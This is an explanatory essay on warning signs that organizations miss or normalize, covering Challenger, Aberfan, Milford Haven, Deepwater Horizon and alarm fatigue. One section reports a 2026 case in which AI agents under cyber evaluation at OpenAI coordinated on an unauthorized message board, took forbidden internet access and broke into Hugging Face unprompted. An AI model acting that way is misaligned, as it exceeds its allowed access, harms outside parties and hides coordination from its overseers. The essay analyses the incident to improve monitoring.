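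The assessment team then briefed managers with slides. The title of one suggested that test data showed the damage estimates to be cautious. The slide's last lines gave the size of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests. The piece was 640 times larger than anything in the data, so the tests were poor evidence of how much damage it could do, but a manager who read only the title would have been reassured.

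### Drifting culture or managers' choices

Vaughan began her research expecting to find managers who broke safety rules under pressure to launch. She concluded that they had mostly followed the rules, in a culture where O-ring damage had already come to count as acceptable. Much of the testimony supports her. Boisjoly said he had been comfortable flying at normal temperatures. On the day of the teleconference, NASA had called off a launch because of crosswinds, for which there was a written limit. There was no written limit for O-ring temperature, so from Mulloy's point of view the engineers were the ones departing from the standard.

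The Rogers Commission put more weight on what individuals did. It concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarizes the commission's verdict as a failure to prevent "a predictable accident". Boisjoly felt the pressure from Marshall strongly, while Mason testified that Marshall's remarks made little difference to him.

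Parts of that night are also hard to describe as rule-following. McDonald pointed out that the motor was supposedly qualified only down to 40°F. Mulloy answered that this limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called that reading asinine, because so large a mass of fuel would hardly cool even in extreme cold. A custom of tolerating erosion also doesn't explain why Reinartz withheld from Aldrich a contractor's advice against launching, when Reinartz's own deputy thought Aldrich should hear it.

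Drift seems to explain the four years of erosion better, while managers' choices seem to explain the last twelve hours better. *Columbia* strengthens Vaughan's case, because NASA had replaced managers and reorganized after *Challenger*, yet a similar failure followed. The Board adopted much of her account, but it was not entirely independent of her, since she worked on its staff and helped write the chapter comparing the two accidents. The Board also found heavy schedule pressure. NASA headquarters wanted a major piece of the International Space Station in orbit by 19 February 2004, and managers had a screensaver counting down to that date.

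### Starliner

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried astronauts for the first time. Five thrusters shut down as it approached the space station, and for a short time the capsule could not fully control its movement. The crew and mission control recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked. NASA (2026) now classes the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, although nobody was hurt.

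Thrusters had failed on both earlier uncrewed test flights. Even before the 2019 flight, tests had indicated that the thrusters might run hotter than their qualified limits, according to The Space Review. NASA administrator Jared Isaacman wrote to staff that investigations of earlier flights had stopped at the immediate cause or accepted an unexplained anomaly (NASASpaceflight, 2026). This is close to Vaughan's cycle, since the fault recurred, nobody fully explained it, and the next flight went ahead with people aboard.

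Isaacman also blamed more than 30 launch attempts for "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue" (Central Florida Public Media, 2026). Investigators found that staff saw leaders at both NASA and Boeing as too tolerant of risk and dismissive of dissent (SpaceQ, 2026). The investigators' finding is about perceptions, and Isaacman was judging decisions made before he arrived. But the managers did break the pattern at the end by bringing Starliner home without its two astronauts, who returned months later in a SpaceX capsule.

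### How much a safe outcome proves

A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a fault destroys a shuttle with probability p on each flight, the chance of n safe flights in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 5% risk per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is still 29%. That chance falls below 1 in 20 only when the risk per flight exceeds about 12%. Those 24 flights are also weak evidence about the safety of a launch much colder than any of them.

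In triage, a past closure is even weaker evidence than a past shuttle flight. NASA recovered nearly all its boosters, so engineers could see how close each O-ring had come to failing. But when a security analyst, or software trained on past closures, closes an alert because analysts closed the last forty like it, usually nobody has checked whether those forty closures were right.

Forty closures may also rest on one investigation. After the accident, Aldrich went back through the flight reviews and found a technical case for accepting erosion in the one held after 41-B. The review after 51-C referred back to that case, and later reviews noted only that erosion had happened again and was not a concern. The seemingly long record of engineering judgments was mostly a single calculation from early 1984, and erosion of the 51-B nozzle ring had already exceeded the limit it had set.

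## Disaster incubation and bad news that does not travel upward

NASA's managers knew about the O-ring erosion and the foam strikes and had decided to accept both. Before some other disasters, nobody made such a decision, because different people had seen different signs of danger and never compared them. The British sociologist Barry Turner described such cases in a 1976 paper and a book, *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He used the term "incubation period" for the time before a disaster when contrary signs accumulate unnoticed or misunderstood.

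*The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) compared the public inquiries into three British disasters: the collapse of a heap of mining waste at Aberfan in 1966, a collision at the Hixon level crossing in 1968 and a fire at the Summerland leisure centre in 1973. In all three cases, the organizations involved had held rigid beliefs about where danger lay. Other problems, which Turner called decoys, had drawn attention away from the real hazard, and officials had neglected complaints from outsiders.

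Turner defined a disaster partly by the surprise it causes. UNESP's *A incubação dos desastres*, a set of Brazilian teaching slides on a later edition of his book, quotes his definition of a disaster as an event with major unintended consequences that results from the collapse of precautions people had previously accepted as adequate. The slides add that knowledge of risk is unevenly spread in a society, so it makes sense to ask who was surprised. At Aberfan, the people responsible for the waste were more surprised than some of the people living below it.

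### Aberfan, stage by stage

The state-owned National Coal Board ran a colliery at Aberfan, a village in South Wales, and piled the waste in heaps called tips on the hillside above. On 21 October 1966, Tip No. 7 slid into the junior school and several houses, killing 144 people, 116 of them children.

Turner's sequence begins with a "notionally normal" state, in which people share beliefs about what is dangerous and take precautions to match. The coal industry believed the danger was underground. Mining law dealt at length with gas, explosions and roof falls but said almost nothing about the stability of tips. Colliery staff chose the site for Tip No. 7 in 1958 without surveying the ground, and the tip ended up over a spring.

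Single Aspect's *Aberfan remembered*, a personal website about the disaster, traces the ignored warnings of the incubation period back to a report from 1927. After a tip slid a few miles away in 1939, engineers wrote a memorandum on how to prevent such slides. AGU (2016), the landslide blog of the American Geophysical Union, quotes the official Tribunal of Inquiry's judgment that the disaster would probably not have happened if people had heeded the memorandum, but that it lay forgotten in a drawer until 1965. Aberfan's own Tip No. 4 slid about 500 metres in 1944, and Tip No. 7 slid in 1963, three years before it reached the school.

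Outsiders complained too. In 1963 an engineer at the local council wrote to the Coal Board about the danger from waste tipped above the school. The Conservative MP David Gibson-Watt (1967), speaking in the House of Commons about the Tribunal's report, said that several organizations had complained and that the report completely exposed the lack of communication inside the Coal Board.

Aberfan also had a decoy hazard, a fine, wet waste called "tailings". Much of the complaining was about the tailings, which residents thought were the main danger, and the Coal Board admitted that they were a problem. The tailings were a real hazard, but attending to them probably helped both sides feel that they were dealing with the risk from the tip, while the tip kept growing over its spring.

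No one person had all the information. The memorandum was in a drawer, older villagers remembered the 1944 slide, and the complaints were in correspondence between the council and the Coal Board. The staff in charge of tipping were mechanical engineers, who knew about cranes and tramways but less about groundwater than civil engineers would have known.

Incubation ends with a precipitating event that nobody can explain away, followed by immediate damage, which Turner called the "onset" of the disaster. Early on the morning of the disaster, the crew at the top of Tip No. 7 found that it had sunk several metres. They had no working telephone, so one of them walked down to report it. At about a quarter past nine the tip gave way. The Tribunal concluded that a telephone call would not have saved lives, so by then even a perfect channel for warnings would have been too late.

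People improvise in the rescue stage. Hansard (1967), the official record of Parliament, includes the account of a minister who went straight to Aberfan. He first had to settle who was responsible for what, and he put the Coal Board in charge of stabilizing the tip and the local council in charge of the rescue work.

The last stage, "full cultural readjustment", comes when an inquiry changes what people believe and the rules they follow. The Tribunal blamed the Coal Board and recommended a national tip safety committee with qualified experts. Parliament passed a law on tips in 1969. A second AGU (2016) post cites the absence of another Aberfan in the United Kingdom as a sign that the recommendations worked. They probably did, although the closure of most British collieries must have helped.

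### Scattered signs and accepted signs

Failing to detect a warning and ignoring one are different failures that call for different remedies, since people can ignore only a warning they have detected. Even so, writers on disasters often treat Turner's incubation and Diane Vaughan's normalization of deviance as the same idea. Laugé, Sarriegi and Torres, in a conference paper on emergency management, cite both for the finding that crises have long incubation times, with many warnings "ignored or not detected".

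Sending more reports to a group that has normalized a fault will do little. Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, already had the erosion data and needed someone to challenge the standard by which he judged it. During incubation, by contrast, nobody has enough of the evidence to be alarmed, and combining it may be enough to raise the alarm. Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, did not know about the launch constraint, so the *Challenger* accident involved both normalization and scattered evidence, at different levels of the same organization.

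One way to tell normalization from incubation is to ask what the best-informed person believed. The organization had normalized the problem if that person knew about it and thought it acceptable, but the danger was incubating if even that person knew only part of it. Aberfan was mostly incubation, with probably some normalization too, since the 1963 slide hurt nobody and tipping continued.

### Why people keep bad news to themselves

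*Disaster Incubation*, an essay revisiting Turner's book, attributes incubation to a combination of cognitive and social factors. People fail to recognize a warning sign because of what they already believe, and those who do recognize it may not tell anyone.

The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser studied this reluctance in an experiment published in 1970. Students learned that another participant was to call home about some news, which was good in one version of the experiment and bad in the other. When they met him, they were more likely to tell him which kind it was if the news was good. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, for keeping "mum about undesirable messages". The students had not caused the bad news and nobody could punish them for it, so the reluctance does not depend on fear of a boss. But giving a stranger news about his family differs from reporting a safety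 problem to a manager. An employee may be more willing to speak up because of a duty to report, or less willing because they have a career to protect.

Even mild reluctance does a lot of damage when signs have to be combined. Suppose that n signs must all reach the same manager, that each has to pass through k people, and that each person passes a sign on with probability p. If these decisions are independent, the chance that the manager receives all the signs is

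p^(n × k).

Suppose three warning signs must each pass through two people to reach a manager, and each person has an 80% chance of passing a sign on. The manager gets all three signs only 26% of the time. If the chance is 95%, the manager still gets all three only 74% of the time. This calculation assumes that people decide independently, but real colleagues share the same boss and the same beliefs. It still shows how people who are each quite forthcoming can leave a manager with incomplete information.

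In a 2000 paper on what they called organizational silence, Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken moved the question from individuals to whole organizations. They argued that silence starts at the top, because managers dislike negative feedback and many assume that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Managers who think this way tend to centralize decisions, set up few ways for staff to report problems and react badly when someone does. Employees talk to each other and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. Managers then hear no objections and assume that staff agree.

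The 2000 paper was theoretical. In 2003 Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees, 85% of whom said they had at least once felt unable to raise a concern with a boss. The sample is small, and the interviews don't show how many of the concerns were correct. Some silence is also harmless or even useful, because a manager who heard every passing doubt would have to triage those too.

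In a 2004 paper on patient safety, the sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organizations into three cultures by how they handle information. In a pathological culture, leaders care most about their own power and punish people who bring bad news. In a bureaucratic culture, managers care most about rules and departmental boundaries and tend to neglect these people, whose news may fall outside every department's responsibilities. In a generative culture, leaders care most about the organization's mission, so they train people to bring bad news and reward them for it. Westrum also distinguished ways of responding to the news itself. One is the "local fix", in which people repair the case in front of them without asking whether the same problem exists elsewhere.

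The three types are more useful for describing how people handled a particular warning than for labelling a whole company, since one department may welcome bad news that another ignores. Also, if an investigator calls a company's culture bureaucratic because the company neglected a warning, the label can't then explain the neglect.

### OpenAI's early signals in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed them to attack it. In August OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, which gives a fairly clear picture of who knew what beforehand:

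| Date | Who learned something | What they learned | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent was using an unauthorized message board, and there were cases of forbidden internet access | The report describes no action |
| 27 June | On-call staff, after an alert from a monitoring tool | Agents in a cybersecurity evaluation were using a message board and moving through the network | Advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
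| 5 July | Incident responders, after an outage | There was a serious compromise of an internal service | Repaired the service; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19–20 July | Security staff, after another alert | Agents had probably attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July | Began stopping evaluations and told Hugging Face |

Turner's theory fits the early July response well. According to the report, the leaders responsible for detection and response were unaware of the message board and of the significance of the agents' messages. A team elsewhere in the company had seen both kinds of misconduct in May. On-call staff had traced activity to the message board on 27 June, eight days before the July responders started work, so the information did not spread even among the people who handled incidents. The July responders repaired the broken service, which was a local fix in Westrum's sense.

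Press accounts blurred the difference between what an employee knows and what the organization knows. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, describes the company as having seen the signs, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, writes that OpenAI "knew" in late May. The people who knew were a team within OpenAI. This does not excuse the company, which is responsible for how its teams share information, but it affects the remedy. If OpenAI's leaders had known in May, the company would need better judgment more than better reporting.

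The decision of 27 June is harder to classify. The staff knew about the message board and still let the evaluation continue. They may have seen agents misbehave in earlier tests without harm, which would make this a case of normalization. Or they may have thought the alert was a by-product of an evaluation that was supposed to involve hacking, which would be the kind of misunderstanding Turner described. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. He is right that this is a serious gap, because the decision could be careless or sensible depending on what the staff believed the alert meant.

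In *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (New York Times, 29 September 2026), Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report that two employees emailed senior executives months before the breach, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the version of the article in the Indian newspaper DT Next, executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that the company added no security protocols in response.

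OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was committed to safety, took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He also said that the company recognized "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some AI development. Reporters saw the emails, so it is hard to doubt that the employees sent them. The claim that nothing changed rests on anonymous employees. The article also discloses that the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.

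The employees who sent these emails spoke up, and their message reached people with the authority to act, so neither incubation nor the MUM effect explains what happened. If their account is right, this was closer to Westrum's neglected messenger, and the message was neglected because of a release schedule. The employees did not predict an attack on Hugging Face in their emails, and an executive who receives general worries about monitoring every month can't stop a release for each one. But the weakness they identified mattered. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

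The problem may go back further. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, citing five people familiar with the matter, reports that staff had been raising security concerns with leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. The concerns were mainly about outsiders stealing the company's technology. Some staff came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors, though OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in security. Morrison and Milliken would expect employees with that belief to stop raising concerns, but these employees evidently continued for some time.

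OpenAI is now writing rules on which agent behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorized coordination between agents, and on who may pause or end an evaluation. It also expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers could not meet in 1986. These changes directly address the May observation and the June decision, but they would help less when executives have read a warning and set it aside.

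### Recognizing incubation before the disaster

The main objection to Turner's theory is that nobody can identify an incubation period until a disaster has ended it. He studied only organizations that had had a disaster. Any large organization has forgotten memoranda, unanswered complaints and alerts that staff decided not to act on, and usually nothing terrible follows. The theory also doesn't specify when incubation starts. At Aberfan, one could date it from the report of 1927, the memorandum of 1939 or the choice of site in 1958. Hindsight bias makes all of these look more telling than they did at the time.

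OpenAI's own account has this problem. The company wrote that some early signals could have led to an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that staff improved the monitor used in their review using the investigation's findings. A monitor's ability to detect the incident it was tuned on is weak evidence that it would catch the next one. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued the company, alleging among other things that the attack was foreseeable, so a court may also consider that question.

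The objection is strong, but it does not refute the theory. Some of the signs were recorded as warnings at the time. The council engineer wrote about danger to the school three years before the tip reached it, and OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert two weeks before the breach. The theory still lacks evidence about comparison cases, such as how many other tips prompted similar letters but did not slide.

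Suppose 1% of industrial sites have a serious accident within five years, and 95% of those sites had scattered, unconnected warning signs beforehand. If 80% of the safe sites had such signs too, finding them at a site raises its risk only from 1% to about 1.2%. If only 20% of the safe sites had them, the risk rises to about 4.6%, which would justify an inspection. An inquiry into a disaster can supply the 95% figure but not the share of safe sites with warning signs, because investigators never visit those sites.

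A forward-looking test of Turner's theory would have to begin with a written definition of an incubation sign, such as an unresolved anomaly that two departments each know about but have never discussed. Researchers would then look for such signs at many sites, record what they found before any accidents happened, and wait. The people who later judge whether an accident occurred, and how serious it was, should not know which sites had scored badly. The theory would pass the test if sites with more signs had more accidents, after allowing for size and type of work, and fail if they did not.

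Such a study would be slow and expensive. At the accident rate assumed above, 1,000 sites would produce only about ten serious accidents in five years. Researchers could count smaller accidents and near misses instead, but the sites that report the most near misses may be those where people are most willing to report them, which Westrum would take as a sign of health. Researchers who found a letter about a tip above a school would also have to tell someone, and a good response would remove that site from the experiment.

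## Alarm floods and deliberate silencing in industrial control rooms

In the control room of a refinery or a drilling rig, nearly every sign of danger reaches the same desk, sometimes one every few seconds, whereas at Aberfan the signs were scattered among people who never compared them. Operators can miss a warning because it arrives with hundreds of others, in what engineers call an alarm flood, or because somebody has switched it off. The process industries have had detailed guidance on both problems since the 1990s.

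### How one fault becomes hundreds of alarms

Suppose a pump feeding a row of vessels stops. Flow into the first vessel falls, its level, pressure and temperature drift, and the disturbance passes to the next vessel. Automatic controllers open and close valves to compensate, which upsets other parts of the plant. Every reading that crosses a threshold raises an alarm, and many instruments have two thresholds, "low" and "very low". With ten vessels, four instruments on each and two thresholds per instrument, one stopped pump can raise 80 alarms. All of them are accurate, but the operator needs to be alerted to the fault only once, and nearly all the alarms report its consequences.

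Some readings then hover around a threshold and cross it repeatedly, which engineers call chattering. If 16 of the 80 alarms each sound ten more times, the total reaches 240. Engineers can prevent most chattering with a deadband, which makes the alarm sound when a reading rises above a threshold T but clear only when the reading falls below T − d, so small fluctuations don't set it off again. They can also add a delay, so that the alarm sounds only if the reading stays above T for, say, 30 seconds, but this gives the operator 30 seconds less to respond to a real problem.

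Engineers also tend to set thresholds for normal running, so low-flow alarms sound during a shutdown even though low flow is expected then. Computerized control systems have made alarms easier to add. A new one takes a few keystrokes, whereas each alarm on an old wall panel needed its own wiring and lamp, so designers had to choose which ones to include.

### Milford Haven, 24 July 1994

On a Sunday morning, a severe thunderstorm crossed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Lightning started a fire in the unit that distils crude oil, and staff shut that unit down. The storm disturbed other units too, but operators tried to keep running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into petrol and lighter products.

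During the disturbance, an outlet valve on the debutanizer, one of the cracker's vessels, closed and stuck. The control system showed it as open, according to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. Pumps kept sending liquid hydrocarbons into the vessel. Once it was full, the liquid could leave only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare, the stack where a refinery burns off surplus gas. The liquid overfilled a drum on the way to the flare, and a corroded outlet pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded roughly five hours after the trouble began, injuring 26 people.

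The regulator's full report, published in 1997, counted 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes. Two operators had to recognize, acknowledge and act on one every 2.4 seconds. The system displayed 87% of its 2,040 alarms as high priority, although many only supplied information. If the same share of the alarms that sounded were high priority, an operator who ignored the rest would still have faced about 240.

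The operators missed that liquid was going into the debutanizer and none was coming out. The control panel graphics gave no overview of the process, so to see this they had to compare readings from different displays while acknowledging alarms. A single screen showing both flows might have helped them much more than another alarm.

The 275 alarms were only partly to blame. The valve had stuck hours earlier, so the operators' best chance of finding it came before those last 11 minutes. The Health and Safety Executive also criticized poor maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and the attempt to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down.

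### What counts as an alarm, and how many are too many

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a body of industrial companies, first published its alarm guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999. The fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024), adds material on remote sites and aligns its terminology with the formal standards, according to Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024). The main ones are ISA-18.2, which the International Society of Automation revised in 2016, and IEC 62682, an international standard based largely on ISA-18.2, whose second edition appeared in 2022. PECM's *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods* describes both standards as aligned with EEMUA 191.

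None of the three is a law, but Britain's Health and Safety Executive counts IEC 62682 as relevant good practice in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, though that page lists the 2015 version and the third edition of the EEMUA guide. A trade white paper published on Digital Refining reports that some insurers have threatened to raise premiums for plants without an active alarm management programme.

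ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 define an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response from the operator. A message that requires no action from the operator belongs in a log or on a display. Many of Milford Haven's 2,040 alarms would not have met this definition.

To apply the definition, a team of operators and engineers reviews the proposed alarms one at a time, a process called rationalization. For each alarm, they ask what could cause it, what the operator should do, how long the operator has, and what happens if nobody responds. For example, if nobody responds to a high liquid level in a flare drum, liquid enters pipework meant for gas. The operator should cut the flow into the drum, and has until the drum fills to do so. The team uses these answers to set the alarm's threshold and priority, and writes them down. If the team can't name a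 response, they delete the alarm.

ISA-18.2 also suggests approximate targets for each operator's workload:

| Measure | Suggested target |
|---|---|
| Average rate | About 6 alarms an hour, with 12 as the most an operator can manage |
| Start of a flood | More than 10 alarms in 10 minutes |
| End of a flood | Fewer than 5 alarms in 10 minutes |
| Time spent in flood | Less than about 1% |
| Mix of priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high |

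At Milford Haven, each operator's share was about 125 alarms per ten minutes, more than 12 times the rate at which a flood begins. A plant can meet the 1% target and still spend seven hours a month in flood. Monthly averages reveal little about the worst 15 minutes, when alarms matter most, so a plant should also examine its largest floods individually.

### Three ways to silence an alarm

Even in a well-designed system, someone will sometimes need to silence an alarm, for example because a sensor has failed. The standards allow three methods of doing this, each with different controls.

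| Method | Who starts it | What ends it | Record and authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelving | The operator, for instance when a faulty sensor keeps raising an alarm | A timer, after which the alarm returns by itself | The system logs the action and lists all shelved alarms on screen; site rules set the maximum time and decide who may shelve important alarms |
| Suppression by design | Logic that engineers wrote in advance, such as hiding a low-flow alarm while the pump is off | A change in the condition of the plant | Engineers document the logic and get approval for it as a change to the plant |
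| Taking out of service | Authorized staff, usually for maintenance | A formal return to service | Written approval and a reason, plus substitute protection where the alarm matters for safety |

The standards let each site set the maximum time an alarm can stay shelved. Many sites choose a single shift, so that the next crew does not start work with alarms silenced without its knowledge. An alarm taken out of service has no such timer and stays off until somebody restores it, so regular reviews of the out-of-service list are important.

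Suppression by design does the most to prevent floods, because it hides the alarms for a fault's expected consequences and leaves the alarm for the fault itself. But it can also hide a second fault that looks like a consequence of the first. After the Milford Haven storm, an engineer might reasonably have wanted to hide low-flow alarms downstream of the units that had lost their feed. Doing so could have hidden the missing flow out of the debutanizer, the operators' best clue.

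Some researchers have tried to identify floods automatically instead of suppressing parts of them. In 2013 Yue Cheng, Iman Izadi and Tongwen Chen compared floods as sequences of alarms by adapting the Smith–Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to find similar stretches in two DNA sequences. They gave less weight to the order of alarms that arrived almost together, since that order is partly chance. If a new flood resembles a past one, the operator can look up what caused the past one. This should work well for recurring faults but is less promising for rare accidents, because an archive may contain nothing like them, and an operator who trusts the nearest match could investigate the wrong fault for the first few minutes.

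### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas and oil burst from a well under the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon* in the Gulf of Mexico and ignited. Eleven of the 126 people aboard died. The rig's chief electronics technician, Michael Williams, later testified that it was standard practice to keep some detectors "inhibited". An inhibited detector would still report gas to the control panel but would not set off an alarm. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011), the purpose was to stop false alarms from waking the crew at night.

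Williams said he had discovered the practice about a year earlier and complained repeatedly, most recently three days before the explosion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010), he was told that no one from the offshore installation manager down wanted people woken at 3 a.m. by false alarms.

Inhibiting the detectors for a single night is defensible. Tired people make mistakes in dangerous work like drilling, and a crew woken by false alarms may stop believing them. Suppose a serious gas release happens on one night in 10,000. Inhibiting the detectors tonight will almost certainly cause no harm. But over five years the chance of at least one release is about 17%, and a fleet of 50 such rigs would have about nine on average. If the setting carries over from one night to the next, nobody has to weigh the five-year risk.

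Another safeguard on the rig protected the control panel for the blowout preventer, the assembly of valves meant to seal the well. Air pressure kept gas out of the panel, and the panel was supposed to lose power if the pressure dropped. Opening the panel's doors also cut the power, so the crew bypassed the shutdown. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, a crew member had told the chief electrician that the bypass had been in place for five years and that Transocean's other rigs did the same.

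Transocean, which owned the rig, disputed Williams's account. In a statement carried by Fox News, the company said that the rig's hundreds of fire and gas alarms were in good condition and not bypassed, that someone on the bridge sounded the general alarm when conditions required it, and that too many false alarms can be a safety risk. The company also released part of an April 2010 inspection report. According to the excerpt quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, no gas detectors were inhibited except those being serviced.

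The inspection is good evidence of the detectors' condition at the time it took place, but weaker evidence of what the crew did at night. An audit for BP the previous September had found two gas detectors and seven fire detection devices out of order. A panel near the drill floor was also displaying faults that, according to the Coast Guard, made the fire and gas system inoperable. The driller and assistant driller on duty did not know about them. Still, the Coast Guard's account of the inhibited detectors rests on Williams's testimony.

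The inhibited detectors may not have made much difference that night, because gas alarms did reach the bridge. The officer on watch, whose main job was to keep the rig in position over the well, received several. Standard procedure required her to sound the general alarm by hand once two or more detectors had gone off, but she did so only after the explosions. "It was a lot to take in," she told investigators. According to the National Academies, the bridge team could monitor drilling, power and machinery as well as fire and gas, so she was probably facing something like an alarm flood.

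She could also have shut down the engines, a likely source of ignition, but nobody had trained her to do so when gas alarms sounded. The Coast Guard thought an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions in the engine room area. But shutting down the engines would also have cut the power that held the rig in position, which could have damaged the connection to the well.

*Critical Alarms*, an article on the maritime news site gCaptain, takes "inhibited" to mean that the detectors could still raise alarms but could not trigger automatic action. It describes the dilemma of whether to leave such action to people or computers, since trained staff may be overwhelmed in a rare blowout, while a computer may cut the power during a storm. The Coast Guard interpreted the word differently, but in both accounts the crew's warning depended on one busy person. The international code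 that applied to the rig gave no guidance on whether gas detection should trigger a shutdown, and the Coast Guard recommended that the code cover this.

### An owner, a reason and an expiry

If Williams was right, the inhibited detectors had an owner, because the installation manager supported the practice, and they had a reason. But the inhibition had no expiry. If the crew had shelved the alarms under the rules above, the shelving would have ended with the shift, and somebody would have had to renew it the next night. After a month, the log would have contained thirty renewals for the same detectors, a good reason to repair or move them. People can renew a shelved alarm by reflex, so the timer helps only if someone with the authority to order repairs reads the log.

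Software triage often lacks all three. When a program closes an alert because it scored below a threshold, the record may include the score, but no person decided to silence that particular alert and nothing brings it back later. A control room operator has a list of shelved alarms, but the FBI reviewers who never see low-scoring social media posts have no list of those posts.

An organization can apply the industrial rules to the filters that close its alerts, but it can't copy them directly. A refinery can rationalize 2,040 alarms because it knows in advance what they are, while a security team may receive 10,000 alerts a day, some of a kind that nobody has seen before. Each of the team's filters would have a named owner, a written reason and an expiry date that only the owner could extend. For example, a filter that mutes unusual-login alerts during an office move would expire when the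 move is over.

Software that learned from past decisions is harder to treat this way, because its reasons for closing an alert may be spread over thousands of examples. The nearest equivalent is probably for a named person to approve each version for a limited period and check a sample of the alerts it closed before renewing the approval.

Expiry dates also create work. A team with 300 muting rules that each last three months would have to review about five every working day. That is manageable if each review takes ten minutes, but a team already behind on its alerts will be tempted to renew the rules without reading them. It would do better to let most of them lapse and see which alerts come back.

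## Alert fatigue in hospitals and security operations centres

If Williams was right, the crew of *Deepwater Horizon* inhibited gas detectors because false alarms kept waking people at night. Nurses and security analysts get false alarms throughout their shifts, and many of them stop reacting to alarms instead of disabling them. Alert fatigue is a slower, weaker or absent response to alerts in people who have received many false ones.

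### Overload, distrust and rational neglect

A nurse can ignore an alarm for reasons other than the tiredness that the word "fatigue" suggests. She may have more alarms than she has time for, so that she would miss some even if every one were genuine. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, reports that responding to alarms takes up 35% of an intensive care nurse's working time. She may also have learned, even on a quiet ward, to distrust a monitor that is usually wrong, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

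Or she may have judged, correctly, that most alarms are not worth checking. If a check costs c and catching a real problem is worth B, checking pays only when

p × B > c,

where p is the precision of the alarm. Suppose a check takes two minutes and one alarm in 500 needs action. The nurse then gives up nearly 17 hours of other care for each problem she finds. That is worth it for a cardiac arrest but not for a loose sensor. Neglect of this kind is rational, and it should end as soon as she learns that the alarms have become more precise. Distrust may last longer, and extra staff would relieve overload without curing it.

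James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton tested the cry-wolf effect in an experiment published in 1995. Students worked on a demanding task while alarms sounded, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were genuine. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be genuine, a pattern called probability matching. The others responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

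Matching the response rate to the share of genuine alarms is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes real alarms from false ones. If 75% are genuine, someone who responds to 75% of them at random is right 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), while someone who always responds is right 75% of the time. So the students were probably not just working out which strategy would give the best results.

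Professionals may behave differently. In 2009 Christopher Wickens and colleagues published a study of 495 conflict alerts, which warn American air traffic controllers that two aircraft may come too close. Of these alerts, 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the additional unanswered alerts were true or that controllers responded more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They could judge an alert at a glance because the traffic was already on their screens, whereas a nurse in another room has to walk to the bed to check an alarm.

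### Alarms in intensive care

Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco throughout March 2013 (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The 77 beds produced 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 audible alarms a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

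Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms against the stored recordings and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient accounted for 45% of these alarms because the signal from the limb electrodes was weak. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were also false.

The false alarm rate also varied by type. About 97% of alarms for ventricular bradycardia, a slow heart rhythm, were false, compared with 32% of those for ventricular fibrillation, which kills within minutes. A nurse who distrusted every alarm equally would be too skeptical of ventricular fibrillation alarms, most of which were real.

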